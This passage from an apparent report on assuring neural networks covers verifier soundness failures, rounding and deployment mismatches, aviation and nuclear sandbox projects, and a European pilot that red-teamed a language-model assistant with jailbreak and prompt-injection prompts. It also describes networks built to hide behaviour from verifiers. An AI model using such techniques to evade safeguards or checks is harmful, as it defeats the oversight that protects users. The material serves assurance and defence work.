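A stricter threshold might reduce the false alarms to 100 but let 20 dangerous inputs through. False alarms also reduce safety, because people stop trusting alerts. Christensen and colleagues point out that TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system airliners use, often warns pilots unnecessarily. An exit report should therefore give both error rates for the same threshold, measured on data from the intended use.

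As with redundant programs, a firm cannot assume that the network and the monitor fail independently. If both learned from the same pictures, glare that causes the network to fail may also cause the monitor to miss the failure. The firm therefore has to measure how often the monitor detects the network's actual failures, because its detection rate on artificially damaged pictures could be much higher.

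### Proofs about a model of the world

Some researchers want to extend this kind of argument from carts and aircraft to very capable AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes an approach with three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The ACAS Xu analysis is a small example, with the equations of flight as the world model and the 500-foot limit as the specification.

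The case for this programme is that a proof covers everything in the model, while tests cover only the situations somebody thought of. People can also inspect and criticise a world model and a specification, which is hardly possible with billions of network parameters. The model need not be exact, since it can include a range of braking forces instead of one value, or give probabilities instead of certainties.

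Critics reply that this only shifts the difficulty to building the model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson argues that a proof about the physical world applies only to an approximation of it and requires detailed knowledge of the initial conditions, which is rarely available. For some of the most serious risks, such as harm to human biology, nobody has a model that could support such a proof. Khlaaf and Ryan raise a similar concern about the specifications of perception systems.

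*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes guarding against a wrong model by considering many candidates. The monitor evaluates each action under the most dangerous hypothesis that the data leave plausible. If the cart's logs fit both a dry floor and a wet one, the monitor assumes the floor is wet and brakes earlier. The paper's bounds require the true hypothesis to be among the candidates, so they would not cover a patch of oil that nobody had considered. A very cautious system may also reject almost every action.

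Both sides seem right about different systems. The equations for a braking cart are long established and a firm can measure every quantity in them, but nobody has comparable equations for how a patient will act on a chatbot's advice. Most sandbox components lie in between, and a firm can test the model itself during supervised use by recording its predictions and the outcomes. For the cart, the firm could compare predicted and actual stopping distances in the warehouse and apply the zero-failure formula to the results, though the evidence for the brakes would still be statistical, however strong the proof about the controller.

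## Why a reported proof can be wrong

Suppose the exit report on the X-ray sorter states that a verification tool returned "holds" for 430 images. A reader will probably conclude that the sorter in the hospital keeps the urgent mark on those images at every permitted brightness. That follows only if the tool is sound, the firm gave it the right property, the network in the tool computes the same outputs as the product, and nobody has changed the product since. Any of these conditions can fail without any sign of it in the exit report.

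### Planted counterexamples

Even when a verification method is sound, its implementation can contain a bug. If a tool wrongly returns "violated", the firm can run the supposed counterexample and notice the mistake, but a wrong "holds" comes with no counterexample to run. In the 2023 verification competition, the tool Marabou returned "holds" for every problem in a set involving vision transformers, and no other tool found a counterexample to any of them. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

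Zhou and colleagues built networks that they know violate the property being checked. They trained each network to give a wrong answer at a few chosen inputs and to resist attacks everywhere else. They then ran two strong attacks, PGD with 1,000 random starts and AutoAttack, and discarded every planted counterexample that either one found. They did this because many tools begin with an attack, and an easy counterexample would end the run before the proof code started. This left 206 counterexamples in 26 small networks with 10 to 75 inputs. The set also includes problems without planted counterexamples, so developers cannot assume that every property is false.

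| Tool | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | up to 10 | two with average pooling |
| NeuralSAT | up to 10 | the same two |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | two vision transformers and one with Tanh units |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | none (does not support the transformers) |
| PyRAT | 0 | none (does not support the transformers) |

*Calculated from the percentages in Zhou and colleagues. "Up to" means that the number depends on the tool's settings.*

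α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because both calculate bounds with a software library called auto_LiRPA. A pooling layer replaces blocks of neighbouring values with their averages, and the library assumed that the layer always moves along by exactly one block width. In these networks it did not, and the library returned wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Before that, a firm that confirmed its α,β-CROWN proofs with NeuralSAT could have had two tools agree on a false result. A second tool is therefore useful only to the extent that it does not share code with the first.

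### Disagreements in the competition

The 2025 competition included a version of this test in which every property was false, so a verifier that answered "holds" probably had a bug, as Kaulen and colleagues explain. The 2026 version had 60 problems and mixed true and false properties. α,β-CROWN received one penalty on it, and NeuralSAT received eight.

In the 2026 main track, 8 of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. Ladner and colleagues report totals ranging from 1 for α,β-CROWN to 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for the newcomer Agate. These totals include missing and invalid counterexamples, which are less dangerous than false proofs because they cannot make a network look safer than it is. Agate's developer partly blames its total on a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples.

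A clean record in the competition is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the organisers accept a "holds" result unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. For example, SobolBox, which only samples inputs and so cannot prove anything, received credit for nine proofs in a group of image generators, where no other tool proved more than eight.

To settle disagreements, the organisers run each counterexample themselves. In earlier years they allowed a small tolerance at the limits of the perturbation set, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. Since 2026, the input must lie exactly within the set, and the organisers run it on one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that runs networks stored in the common ONNX format. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the counterexample does not refute another tool's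 proof. Some borderline cases still cannot be decided because ONNX Runtime rounds numbers.

### Rounding

Computers usually store fractions in floating point, a format with a fixed number of significant digits. The 32-bit version that many networks use has about seven decimal digits. Above 2^24, or 16,777,216, it can represent only every second whole number, so adding 1 to 2^24 gives 2^24 again. The order of a sum therefore matters:

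1 + 1 + 2^24 − 2^24 = 2

2^24 + 1 + 1 − 2^24 = 0

Most verification tools prove properties of the network in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its calculations and may not have those properties. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function used in some networks. SoftSign divides x by |x| + 1, and in exact arithmetic it always rises with x. In 32-bit arithmetic, it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 but 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. A proof of monotonicity would therefore not hold for the deployed network, though the violation is tiny.

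*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that floating-point errors can make a complete verifier's robustness claims false. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives a clearer picture of how much these errors matter in practice. Murray attacked a certifier that calculates in exact fractions and whose code other researchers had formally verified. He found false certificates on three ordinary image networks, but only at perturbation radii between about 4 × 10^-8 and 2 × 10^-6. His search found none at the radii the certifier's developers had used, which ranged from 0.141 to 0.3.

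Murray then altered the constants of a network that recognizes handwritten digits so that its rounding errors grew about a millionfold. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and at least 24 of those certificates were false. For a similarly altered network that classifies small photos, at least 7.9% of the certificates were false.

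In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks with hidden behaviour that appears only on certain machines or with certain settings. One network recognised 98.11% of handwritten digits when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time, but only 0.11% when the same processor handled one at a time, because the batch size changes the order in which the software adds numbers. They tested eight verification tools, and each one certified some of these networks despite the hidden behaviour.

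Both attacks require somebody to tamper with the network's constants, which is harder to rule out when a firm has downloaded a ready-made model. For a firm that trained its own network, an ordinary software bug is probably the greater risk.

### Mistakes in writing the property

As with general solvers, a competition tool's input file describes a counterexample, not the property itself. Suppose a sorter has three labels, "urgent", "soon" and "normal". A counterexample is an image for which "soon" *or* "normal" scores higher than "urgent". If the engineer writes "and" by mistake, the tool searches only for images where both score higher. It can then correctly return "holds" for a network that labels an urgent image as normal.

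Units are another source of error. Many networks receive pixel values that the software has rescaled, for instance by subtracting an average and dividing by 0.25. A limit of 0.02 on the rescaled values corresponds to a change of only 0.005 in the original ones. The proof is valid, but it covers brightness shifts of up to 0.5% instead of 2%.

If the engineer accidentally swaps the lower and upper limits of an input range, no input meets the precondition and every property holds. A simple test is to ask the tool to prove the opposite property as well. If it returns "holds" for both, either no input meets the precondition or the tool is unsound.

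Different tools can interpret even a correct file differently. According to Ladner and colleagues, the first version of VNN-LIB, the competition's format for properties, had no precise syntax. Developers each wrote their own program to read it, and these programs accepted slightly different files. The second version, released in 2026, comes with a formal grammar and ready-made software for reading it.

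### From the verified model to the product

A firm typically trains a network in one program, exports it to a format such as ONNX and gives the file to a verifier, which converts it again. *TorchLean* (2026) points out that the network's behaviour can change at each conversion. The product may contain another version, which the firm has compressed and compiled for its own hardware.

Quantisation stores a network's constants with fewer digits to save memory and time, which changes the function the network computes. For example, a unit might compute 0.34·x1 − 0.26·x2. If the device stores constants in steps of 0.1, both become 0.3, and the output at x1 = x2 = 1 falls from 0.08 to 0. Devices commonly use 256 levels, which makes each error smaller, but a network can have millions of constants, and their errors can add up. A proof about the original network does not apply to the quantised network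 unless somebody also bounds the difference between their outputs.

Compilation and hardware can also change a network's results in subtler ways. A compiler may merge several operations into one, which skips a rounding step, and a graphics processor splits long sums into parts that it calculates in parallel. *TAO* (2025) lists merged operations, the order of addition and scheduling among the reasons the same network can give different results on different runs.

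Input processing can cause much larger differences than rounding. Suppose a bright line one pixel wide crosses a row of an X-ray, so that four neighbouring pixels have the values 0, 1, 0 and 0. Software that shrinks the image might replace the four pixels with their average, 0.25, or keep only the first, which is 0. If the firm verified the network on averaged images but the hospital's software keeps only the first of every four pixels, the network may never receive the line that reveals a collapsed lung.

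General software verifiers can check the finished program instead of the model, but they are not yet an alternative for a whole network of useful size. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 pieces of neural-network code with known answers. With 15 minutes of processor time per problem, the tools gave the correct answer in 11% of cases on average, a wrong one in 3%, and no answer in the rest. CBMC gave 371 correct answers and 121 false alarms. ESBMC, which Manino and colleagues help to develop, gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones.

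The product can also change after the proof. Retraining the model invalidates the proof, and a new driver or software library can change the arithmetic even if the model file stays the same. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anything in a file changes, shows whether two files are identical. It has to cover the model, the input processing, the 0.7 threshold and the software that runs the network. A compiled network has a different fingerprint from the file it came from, so an assessor has to repeat the compilation and compare the results.

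### Rounding outwards

A tool can account for rounding errors in its own calculations by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. With seven digits, it would replace one third with the range from 0.3333333 to 0.3333334, which contains the true value. The ranges widen with every operation, so the tool can prove less. Murray tested ERAN, the only other public tool he knew of that allows for rounding in networks of this size, on five image networks. On four of them, ERAN's version for graphics processors certified almost nothing in 32-bit arithmetic.

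Murray's own method separately calculates how much rounding can change the outputs and requires that much extra margin. It takes milliseconds per input and loses few certificates except on the network for small photos. He checked the theory in a proof assistant, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but the certifier he ran is a separate program that nobody has formally verified.

Outward rounding does not help if the product adds numbers in a different order from the tool. The sum 1 + 1 + 2^24 − 2^24 needs no rounding when added from left to right, so the tool's lower and upper bounds are both 2. A processor that starts with 2^24 and adds each 1 separately before subtracting returns 0. Szász and colleagues prove that this problem affects interval bounds in general and that knowing the product's exact order solves it. Software that fixes the order exists, but according to *TAO* it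 is slower and takes engineering effort.

Whole-number arithmetic avoids the problem because the order of addition does not affect the result, as long as no number becomes too large to store. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* therefore suggests quantised networks as a solution. If a firm intends to quantise its network anyway, it makes sense to do so before verifying it, provided a tool can handle the quantised version.

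### Proof logs and small checkers

A verifier is a large program built for speed, so checking all its code is rarely realistic. Instead, it can record the reasons for its answer, and a much smaller program can check them. In the small network from the section on proofs, y = h1 + h2 and the inputs lie between −1 and 1. When both units are on, y equals 2·x1, and the verifier records the number 2 for this case. The checker multiplies the known limit x1 ≤ 1 by 2, obtains y ≤ 2, and confirms that y cannot exceed 2.5. The checker doesn't have to repeat the verifier's search for the right number, and it can multiply in exact fractions, without any rounding.

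A complete log contains such numbers for every case, and the checker also confirms that the cases together cover every possibility. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that, for logs of this kind, the time to check a case grows linearly with its size.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added logs and a simple checker to Marabou. In tests on aircraft collision avoidance, *Marabou 2.0* (2024) produced logs for 113 of 180 problems. The checker confirmed more than 99.99% of the 1.46 million cases in those logs, and a trusted general solver confirmed the rest. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's checker itself uses floating-point arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a replacement written in a language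 that also lets developers prove the checker correct.

Marabou simplifies each problem before it starts recording, so its log would not reveal an error in that step. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that logs can also become enormous if the tool has to split the problem into many cases. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shortens them by removing steps that the proof does not need, but leaves abstract interpretation, which many fast tools use, to future work. A firm may therefore have to choose between a tool that can settle its problem and one that can produce a log. The competition does not yet require logs for proofs, although its organisers name this as a long-term goal.

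A checker also needs testing. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes formally verified checkers for general logic solvers. The developers deliberately introduced faults into these checkers to test them. One faulty version passed formal verification even though it printed "verified" whenever it rejected a proof. An authority can look for such errors by giving a checker a few logs with altered numbers.

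### Tool qualification in aviation

In aviation, the standard procedure for deciding how far to trust a tool is DO-330, which accompanies the software standard DO-178C. It applies if an applicant uses a tool to replace, reduce or automate a required activity and nobody checks the tool's output. The strictest of its five levels is for tools whose output becomes part of the most critical aircraft software, because they can introduce errors. A verifier can only overlook errors, so it falls under one of the two lowest levels, depending on how critical the software is and whether the applicant uses the result to justify skipping other work.

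At the lowest qualification level, the applicant mainly states what the tool must do in this project and tests whether it does. This takes much less work than examining the tool's source code, but the tests would have missed the auto_LiRPA bug unless they included the affected kind of pooling layer. Qualification applies to a particular version and use of the tool, so an update may require more work. Because qualification is required only when nobody checks the tool's output, a firm with proof logs could probably concentrate on qualifying the small program that checks them instead of the verifier.

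### What an authority can check for itself

An authority with the model file can write its own version of the property from the sandbox plan and check it with a tool that shares no library with the firm's. It can also test the firm's tool on networks with planted counterexamples, preferably new networks, since developers may have adapted their tools to the public ones. If the firm supplies proof logs, the authority can check them with a program from another source.

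Every reported counterexample should be run on the actual product, starting with the original X-ray and using all the normal input processing. If the product handles one of these images correctly, it may differ from the verified model, in which case the proofs may not apply to it either.

The authority can test proofs in a similar way. According to Ladner and colleagues, the tool ACT looks for bugs in verifiers by comparing a network's outputs on sample inputs with the bounds the verifier calculated. If the firm's tool reports a proof that the score for an image never falls below 0.74, the authority can run the product on thousands of permitted variants of that image. A single score of 0.73 shows that there is an error in the tool, the property or the product. Even if every score is 0.74 or higher, the proof may still be wrong.

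The 0.04 margin between 0.74 and the 0.70 threshold also helps. If the product's scores differ from the verified model's by at most 0.001 on 10,000 images, that margin leaves plenty of room for rounding and conversion errors. Comparing 32-bit results with 64-bit ones would probably expose Murray's altered networks, because their rounding errors are large on ordinary images too. To find behaviour like that of Szász and colleagues' networks, the authority has to use the hospital's own hardware, software and batch size.

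These comparisons cover only the inputs and runs that the authority tried. A parallel processor may add the same numbers in a different order on a later run, and a compiler may have changed the network's response to an image that nobody tested. A proof log does not rule out such differences either. Marabou's checker confirms that a list of constraints has no solution, but not that the list describes the network in the product.

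## What regulators and developers have tried together

Only one of the four joint projects described here used formal verification, and it was not a regulatory sandbox. In ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance), EASA and the aircraft equipment maker Collins Aerospace verified properties of a network that estimates how long a bearing will last. They published their report in April 2023. Britain's nuclear regulators held two sandboxes on AI, one in 2023 and one from September 2025 to March 2026, but both consisted of workshops about planned systems. In a European pilot, an outside tester attacked a working language-model assistant, and the organisers attached the results to an exit report.

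### A network that predicts bearing wear

EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes a neural network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, to help mechanics on the ground replace them shortly before they fail. A bad estimate can lead mechanics to replace a sound bearing or leave a worn one in place, but the network does not control the aircraft.

*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023) describes how Collins verified such an estimator. The estimator's input is a window of successive condition indicators, which are numbers that summarise sensor readings. One indicator might be the strength of the bearing's vibration. The network is convolutional, meaning it applies the same small weighted sum at many positions in the window. It outputs a single number, the remaining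 life.

Stability here has the same form as local robustness for regression. Suppose a recorded window x gives an estimate of 200 hours, and the estimate may move by at most 10 hours when each indicator varies by up to 5%. In symbols, with x_i for the recorded values:

if 0.95·x_i ≤ x′_i ≤ 1.05·x_i for every i, then 190 ≤ f(x′) ≤ 210

All these limits are linear, so existing verification tools accept them.

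Monotonicity reflects the physics of wear. If the vibration is stronger than in the recorded window, the estimate should not be higher:

if x_i ≤ x′_i ≤ 1.05·x_i for every i, then f(x′) ≤ 200

This local version is weaker than full monotonicity because it compares each altered window only with the recorded one. An estimate that fell from 200 hours to 180 and then rose to 195 as the vibration grew would satisfy it. Kirov and colleagues also apply the term "monotonicity" to the sequence of an indicator's values within a window. For example, requiring the vibration to rise steadily could exclude sequences that no real bearing produces.

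The engineers want both properties to hold for every possible window. Kirov and colleagues replaced each global property with a set of local ones around the test data points, which they treat as representative. They left empirical support for this replacement and a mathematical bound on the resulting error to later work. A bearing that wears in an unusual way may therefore produce a window outside all the regions they checked.

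Regulators and developers combined abstract interpretation with a simulation-based search for counterexamples. Unlike the Airbus engineers, they had no complete solver as a third stage, so some properties may remain neither proved nor disproved.

Computing time no longer seems to be the main obstacle for a network of this kind. In a presentation about the project, Darren Cofer of Collins notes that the verification competition includes the same use case (Cofer, 2023, in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*). As described earlier, several tools settled every Collins problem in 2026, although Collins had chosen the problems.

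### Why aviation needs another kind of evidence

Aviation authorities normally want developers to trace each part of a program back to a requirement and to show that their tests exercise all the code. Cofer argues that neither practice works for neural networks, because no single constant in a trained network represents a design decision that an engineer could trace, and because complete test coverage is too easy to achieve.

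The two-unit network from the section on proofs illustrates the second point. The input x1 = 1, x2 = 0 switches both ReLUs on, and x1 = −1, x2 = 0 switches both off. These two tests cover every unit in both states but show almost nothing about whether the output can exceed 2.5 for other inputs. Full coverage therefore doesn't provide the usual evidence that a program does nothing unintended.

EASA's learning assurance framework is meant to fill this gap with objectives for the data, the training and the trained model. EASA reports that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several key objectives in its guidance for Level 1 and 2 applications, which assist people or work with them as a team. ForMuLA also used statistical methods to assess data quality.

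EASA has separate objectives for the stability of the learning algorithm and the stability of the trained model. The learning algorithm is stable if training again on slightly different data produces a similar network. A proof about the bearing estimator covers only the trained model, so the developer would need other evidence about the algorithm, perhaps from training and comparing several networks.

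Aviation engineers also use "stability" and "robustness" in ways that could confuse readers from other sectors. In Cofer's presentation, stability concerns small changes around the training data, while robustness concerns inputs near the boundary of the operational design domain. The X-ray sorter's brightness property would therefore be a stability property. A robustness test might use X-rays taken at the highest exposure the hospital allows. An assessor would need to see the formula behind a claim that an aviation component is "robust" before comparing it with anything else.

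ForMuLA was not an approval of the estimator. EASA describes the report as a theoretical case for using formal methods and does not recommend particular methods or tools. It also says the tools need to handle larger problems, especially models with many inputs. The results went into MLEAP, a project that also studied robustness. EASA expects MLEAP's findings to support its rulemaking on AI, so the evidence from the bearing network may eventually influence requirements for other aircraft systems.

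### Which networks could come first

Cofer suggests two places to start certifying machine learning, one of which is software whose failure would have only minor effects. He thinks the network in such software could be treated as a black box and tested against its requirements. The certification authority might also want a description of the operational design domain, the data and the basic design of the network.

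The other starting point is a simple network, even where a failure could be catastrophic. Its inputs would be a few well-defined sensor readings, each with a minimum and a maximum. The developer would have to show that the network does nothing unintended, using formal methods, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense data. Cofer excludes image inputs and concludes that complex networks cannot yet meet these requirements, so the X-ray sorter would be too complex to qualify.

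Formal methods can also say something about generalisation, which Cofer defines as the network's response to inputs between the training points. Let g(x) be the bearing's true remaining life and f(x) the estimate. If x is a tested input and x′ is a new one close to it, then

|f(x′) − g(x′)| ≤ |f(x′) − f(x)| + |f(x) − g(x)| + |g(x) − g(x′)|

A verifier can bound the first term on the right, and a test measures the second. Suppose these are at most 5 and 10 hours, and engineers know that the true life differs by at most 8 hours between inputs this similar. The error at the new input is then at most 23 hours. The 8-hour figure describes the bearings, not the network, so it has to come from physics or experiments rather than from a verifier. Two bearings with identical readings may still fail at different times.

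The tests also have to be dense enough. With five inputs between 0 and 1, dividing each range into five equal parts makes 3,125 boxes, and testing the centre of each one puts every possible input within 0.1 of a tested value in each coordinate. With 20 inputs, the same spacing would take about 95 trillion tests. This explains why Cofer allows dense data as evidence only for simple networks.

Collins also used the verifier Marabou on a Boeing collision-avoidance network. Cofer reports that, as expected, the aircraft always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction and dangerously close (less than 2,750 metres away). However, Marabou also found unintended behaviour, where the aircraft failed to turn away from an approaching intruder at the minimum distance.

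This second result may be more useful to a developer because it identifies a concrete fault that engineers can reproduce and correct. The partners also built a system with a conventional backup planner. Separate software predicted the paths that the network's plan and the backup plan would produce, then chose between them. One demonstration used an intentionally defective network, which was a sensible way to test the software because a good network might never have required a switch to the backup.

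Industry committees were still developing aviation's standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, according to *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation* (Kirov, 2026). Under the 2023 outline in Cofer's presentation, developers would have to show that the software on the target hardware preserves the properties of the trained model, which addresses the mismatch discussed in the previous section. Applicants can use ForMuLA as an example in the meantime, but they cannot certify a component against the standard until it is finished.

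### Mock safety cases in the nuclear industry

British nuclear law mostly sets goals and leaves the operator to show how it meets them. The operator writes a safety case, which must show, among other things, that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. Under this approach, an operator can easily propose a new technology but may find it hard to know what evidence would be enough. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Environment Agency therefore invited operators to work through examples with them. Their *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector* describes the first attempt, which took eight months.

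The consultancy Adelard drafted a mock case whose top claim is that the system is acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound. To support this, an operator would have to justify three further claims: that the requirements are good enough, that the system meets them at the start, and that it will still meet them later. For the warehouse cart, the derivation of the 0.9·d speed limit would support the first claim, and the proof that the network obeys the limit would support the second. The third would need a plan for dealing with retraining and worn brakes.

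Participants tried to argue each claim, listed the evidence they would need, and looked for anything that would prevent deployment. They did not run a verifier or attack a model. The findings are expert opinions about hypothetical evidence, and the regulators expressly did not adopt them as formal positions.

One of the two applications was inspecting structures and components for defects. Human inspectors, supported by modelling, have around a 90% chance of detecting a defect. An AI system could advise them where to look, or it could decide that some places need no inspection. The second role is riskier because a defect in a place the system has excluded may go unnoticed. The participants recommended starting with the advisory role and with uses that have no safety significance.

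They also wanted the role of machine learning to depend on what would happen if a part failed. Developers could use it to test ideas and support automated processes for parts with low safety significance. For parts with more safety significance, machine learning might help adjust safety margins if the operator treated its uncertainty conservatively. ONR/Environment Agency record that ONR found it difficult to accept machine learning as a primary argument for the most significant parts, although it might provide insight into them.

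### Assuming that the network fails

The other application was a glovebox, a sealed container in which technicians handle highly radioactive material through built-in gloves. Robotic arms would take over the work. In one version, a person controls the arms remotely and the AI system gives physical feedback to prevent collisions. In another, the system works by itself under human supervision. In either case, an arm that breaks the container could release radioactive material.

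The participants did not think anyone could currently make a numerical reliability claim for the AI component, and they worried that such numbers could encourage the wrong behaviour. Where the consequences could be significant, the Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Environment Agency advise users to assume that the component has failed by setting its probability of failure to 1.

Suppose the network orders a dangerous movement in one task out of 1,000, and a separate force limiter fails to stop one dangerous movement out of 1,000. If the two fail independently, an accident happens in one task out of a million. Setting the network's failure probability to 1 raises the calculated accident rate to one in 1,000, however good the network is. If that is too high, the operator has to improve the limiter or reduce the damage that the arm can do.

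To justify autonomous operation, the group proposed replacing the glovebox with a container that can withstand every force the arm might exert in a fault. Like the argument for the cart with the verified brake, this safety argument holds whatever the network does. But the arm could still spill material inside the container or create unnecessary waste, so the group also suggested monitoring for unusual amounts of dust and waste.

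This approach seems right for a hazardous process where the operator can build strong physical protection, but it would be too pessimistic for the X-ray sorter. If a hospital assumed that the sorter misses every urgent case, it would have to prioritize images as it did before, and the sorter would be useless. The hospital therefore needs an estimate of the miss rate, which depends on assumptions about samples and labels.

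ONR and the Environment Agency say rigorous testing is likely to be essential but may not be enough by itself to support a reliability claim. The nuclear participants wanted operators to judge the whole system against its functional requirements and to benchmark it at the extremes of its operating conditions. They also thought some tests should move from the factory to the site, because different lighting or temperature can change the model's performance.

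Several other suggestions would help keep the evidence current. The operator would keep the model fixed, control every modification, and, when the system moves to a new task, assume that existing training data are inadequate unless it can show they are adequate. Diverse monitors would check for changes in behaviour. Another option was a vote requiring two out of four systems to agree, although such systems may fail together.

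### Weld radiographs and radioactive waste

The second nuclear sandbox involved more detailed applications. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes online sessions followed by one-day meetings between regulators and operators. All the proposed components were image-analysis models that stay fixed after training. The participants again used mock assurance cases, but this time some operators brought performance targets.

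Rolls-Royce Submarines and NNB Generation Company, which is building the Hinkley Point C power station, want to use AI to read radiographs of welds. One component would separate clear radiographs from those with defects, and another would decide whether a defect needs action. A radiographer would review all the actionable ones but only a sample of the rest. The target is a 90% probability of detecting actionable defects, at a 95% confidence level, which ONR describes as the current industry standard.

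By the zero-failure formula, a system meets the target if it finds all of 29 independently chosen actionable defects, because 0.9^29 is 0.047. If it misses one, the test needs 46 defects in total. Both test sizes are easily achievable. However, the two components must meet the target together. If each forwards 90% of the actionable defects and their errors are independent, the pair finds 81%.

The operators' target is a detection rate of 90%, although the 2023 participants had considered a numerical claim impossible. The difference is probably that less depends on this figure, since the target accepts that the system will miss one defect in ten and that other safeguards have to deal with those. The project did not test whether the system meets the target.

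A larger problem with the data is that, as ONR describes them, the training and test sets contain images of each type of defect but no normal images. A test on these images can measure how many defects the system finds but not how often it raises a false alarm on a sound weld. The regulators stress the need to balance missed defects against false alarms, which requires both measurements.

An operator also learns little about how many defects the system misses by reviewing only a sample of cleared radiographs. Suppose 1 in 200 radiographs shows an actionable defect and the system misses 10% of those. About 1 in 2,000 cleared radiographs then shows a defect the system missed, so a radiographer who reviews 100 cleared radiographs has only about a 5% chance of finding one. To measure the miss rate, the operator should test the system on radiographs with known defects, perhaps by mixing some into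 its normal work.

The waste application contains two different tasks. For one of them, a camera films drops of radioactive sludge, and the model measures how they deform. An operator uses the result to decide how full to make a storage container. The preliminary target is to characterise at least two drops correctly in every set of three. If a model is right about each drop with probability p, independently of the others, a set meets the target with probability

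3p² − 2p³

For p = 2/3 this is only 74%, so a model that is right on two thirds of drops would often miss the target. At p = 0.95 it rises to 99.3%. Independence is doubtful because the three drops may come from the same sludge under the same lighting. No training data existed yet, but the developers expected to make some by dropping materials with known properties on a test rig.

The other task is to separate intermediate-level waste from low-level waste. A model would identify particular items visually, and a gamma detector without AI would check their radioactivity. The existing manual process sends no waste to the wrong place, and the operators want that to remain true. The model's detection performance is currently about 80%.

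ONR says that the gamma detector verifies the items the AI has identified, so it can correct the model when the model picks out a harmless item. But if the model overlooks a radioactive item, the detector may never examine it. Unless another step covers those overlooked items, an 80% detection rate would fall far short of an error-free process.

### What the nuclear regulators still wanted to know

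ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposed approaches would be incompatible with British nuclear regulation. This finding is encouraging for the operators, but much weaker than a judgment that the approaches are safe enough. It rests on workshop discussions and limited information, and a separate regulatory team would assess any real application.

Some of the missing evidence concerns ordinary engineering. If the requirements are incomplete, nobody can say exactly what counts as a failure. Without a comparison with the existing method, the operator cannot show that the AI reduces risk overall. The regulators also want a rule for how much of the system to recheck after a change, since repeating every test after every small update would be impractical.

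Outside suppliers can make this harder because they may not want to share training data or model details they regard as trade secrets. The operator is still legally responsible for the whole installation, so it needs the expertise to judge the supplier's claims, which ONR says is currently limited in the nuclear sector. The regulators also mention attacks on AI systems and call for strict checks on where data, models and software come from, but they do not report an adversarial test of either application.

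A research report for ONR in April 2026 found that researchers had not yet identified suitable ways to assure AI whose failure would have serious consequences, but that many applications are possible in combination with other technologies. ONR sees signs that a suitable system design may allow an adequate safety demonstration in some cases. This fits the glovebox example, where most of the safety would come from the container.

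Similar work is under way internationally. After the 2023 pilot, the British regulators discussed the idea with their American and Canadian counterparts. The Electric Power Research Institute coordinated an international pilot, and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency organised the first "RegLab" on AI. ONR says that it and the Environment Agency contributed to both, and that international practice informed the second British sandbox.

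### Attacking a language-model assistant

The European pilot went further than the nuclear workshops because it had a working product to test. An Italian start-up had built an assistant that helps organisations write data protection impact assessments, the documents in which they examine a project's privacy risks under EU law. Users converse with it in English, French or Italian. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests.

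The pilot was part of EUSAIR, an EU-funded project that prepares for the AI Act's sandboxes. EUSAIR acted as the competent authority and supplied legal experts. The Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology, where several of the paper's authors work, was the outside tester. The institute had also developed the software that organised the results, so the paper partly describes the institute's own product.

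The tester used StrongReject, a public benchmark of prompts meant to make a model misbehave. In the first run, a "non-trivial proportion" of the attacks succeeded. After the developers added guardrails, the assistant resisted more of the attacks in a later run. A second test, written for this project, compared how well the assistant completed impact assessments with different underlying models and in different languages.

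The sandbox helped the start-up learn about a weakness and reduce it before the product reached the market. But Buscemi and colleagues publish no success rates, so readers cannot tell whether the guardrails stopped most of the attacks or only a few.

The improvement may also be specific to the benchmark. Suppose 60 of 300 attack prompts succeed at first and only 15 succeed after the developers add guardrails. If the developers looked at those 60 prompts while building the guardrails, the new result partly measures whether they blocked those particular prompts. Fresh prompts would be a fairer test, and attacks designed around the new guardrails would be better still, as the CAISI hijacking tests suggest.

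It is also unclear which threat the figure covers. The paper describes the attacks as prompt injection, where an attacker puts instructions into material that a model reads, but also calls the result jailbreak resistance. In a jailbreak, users themselves try to get the model to break its rules. An assistant that resists one type of attack may still be vulnerable to the other, so an exit report should describe the attacks as well as naming the benchmark.

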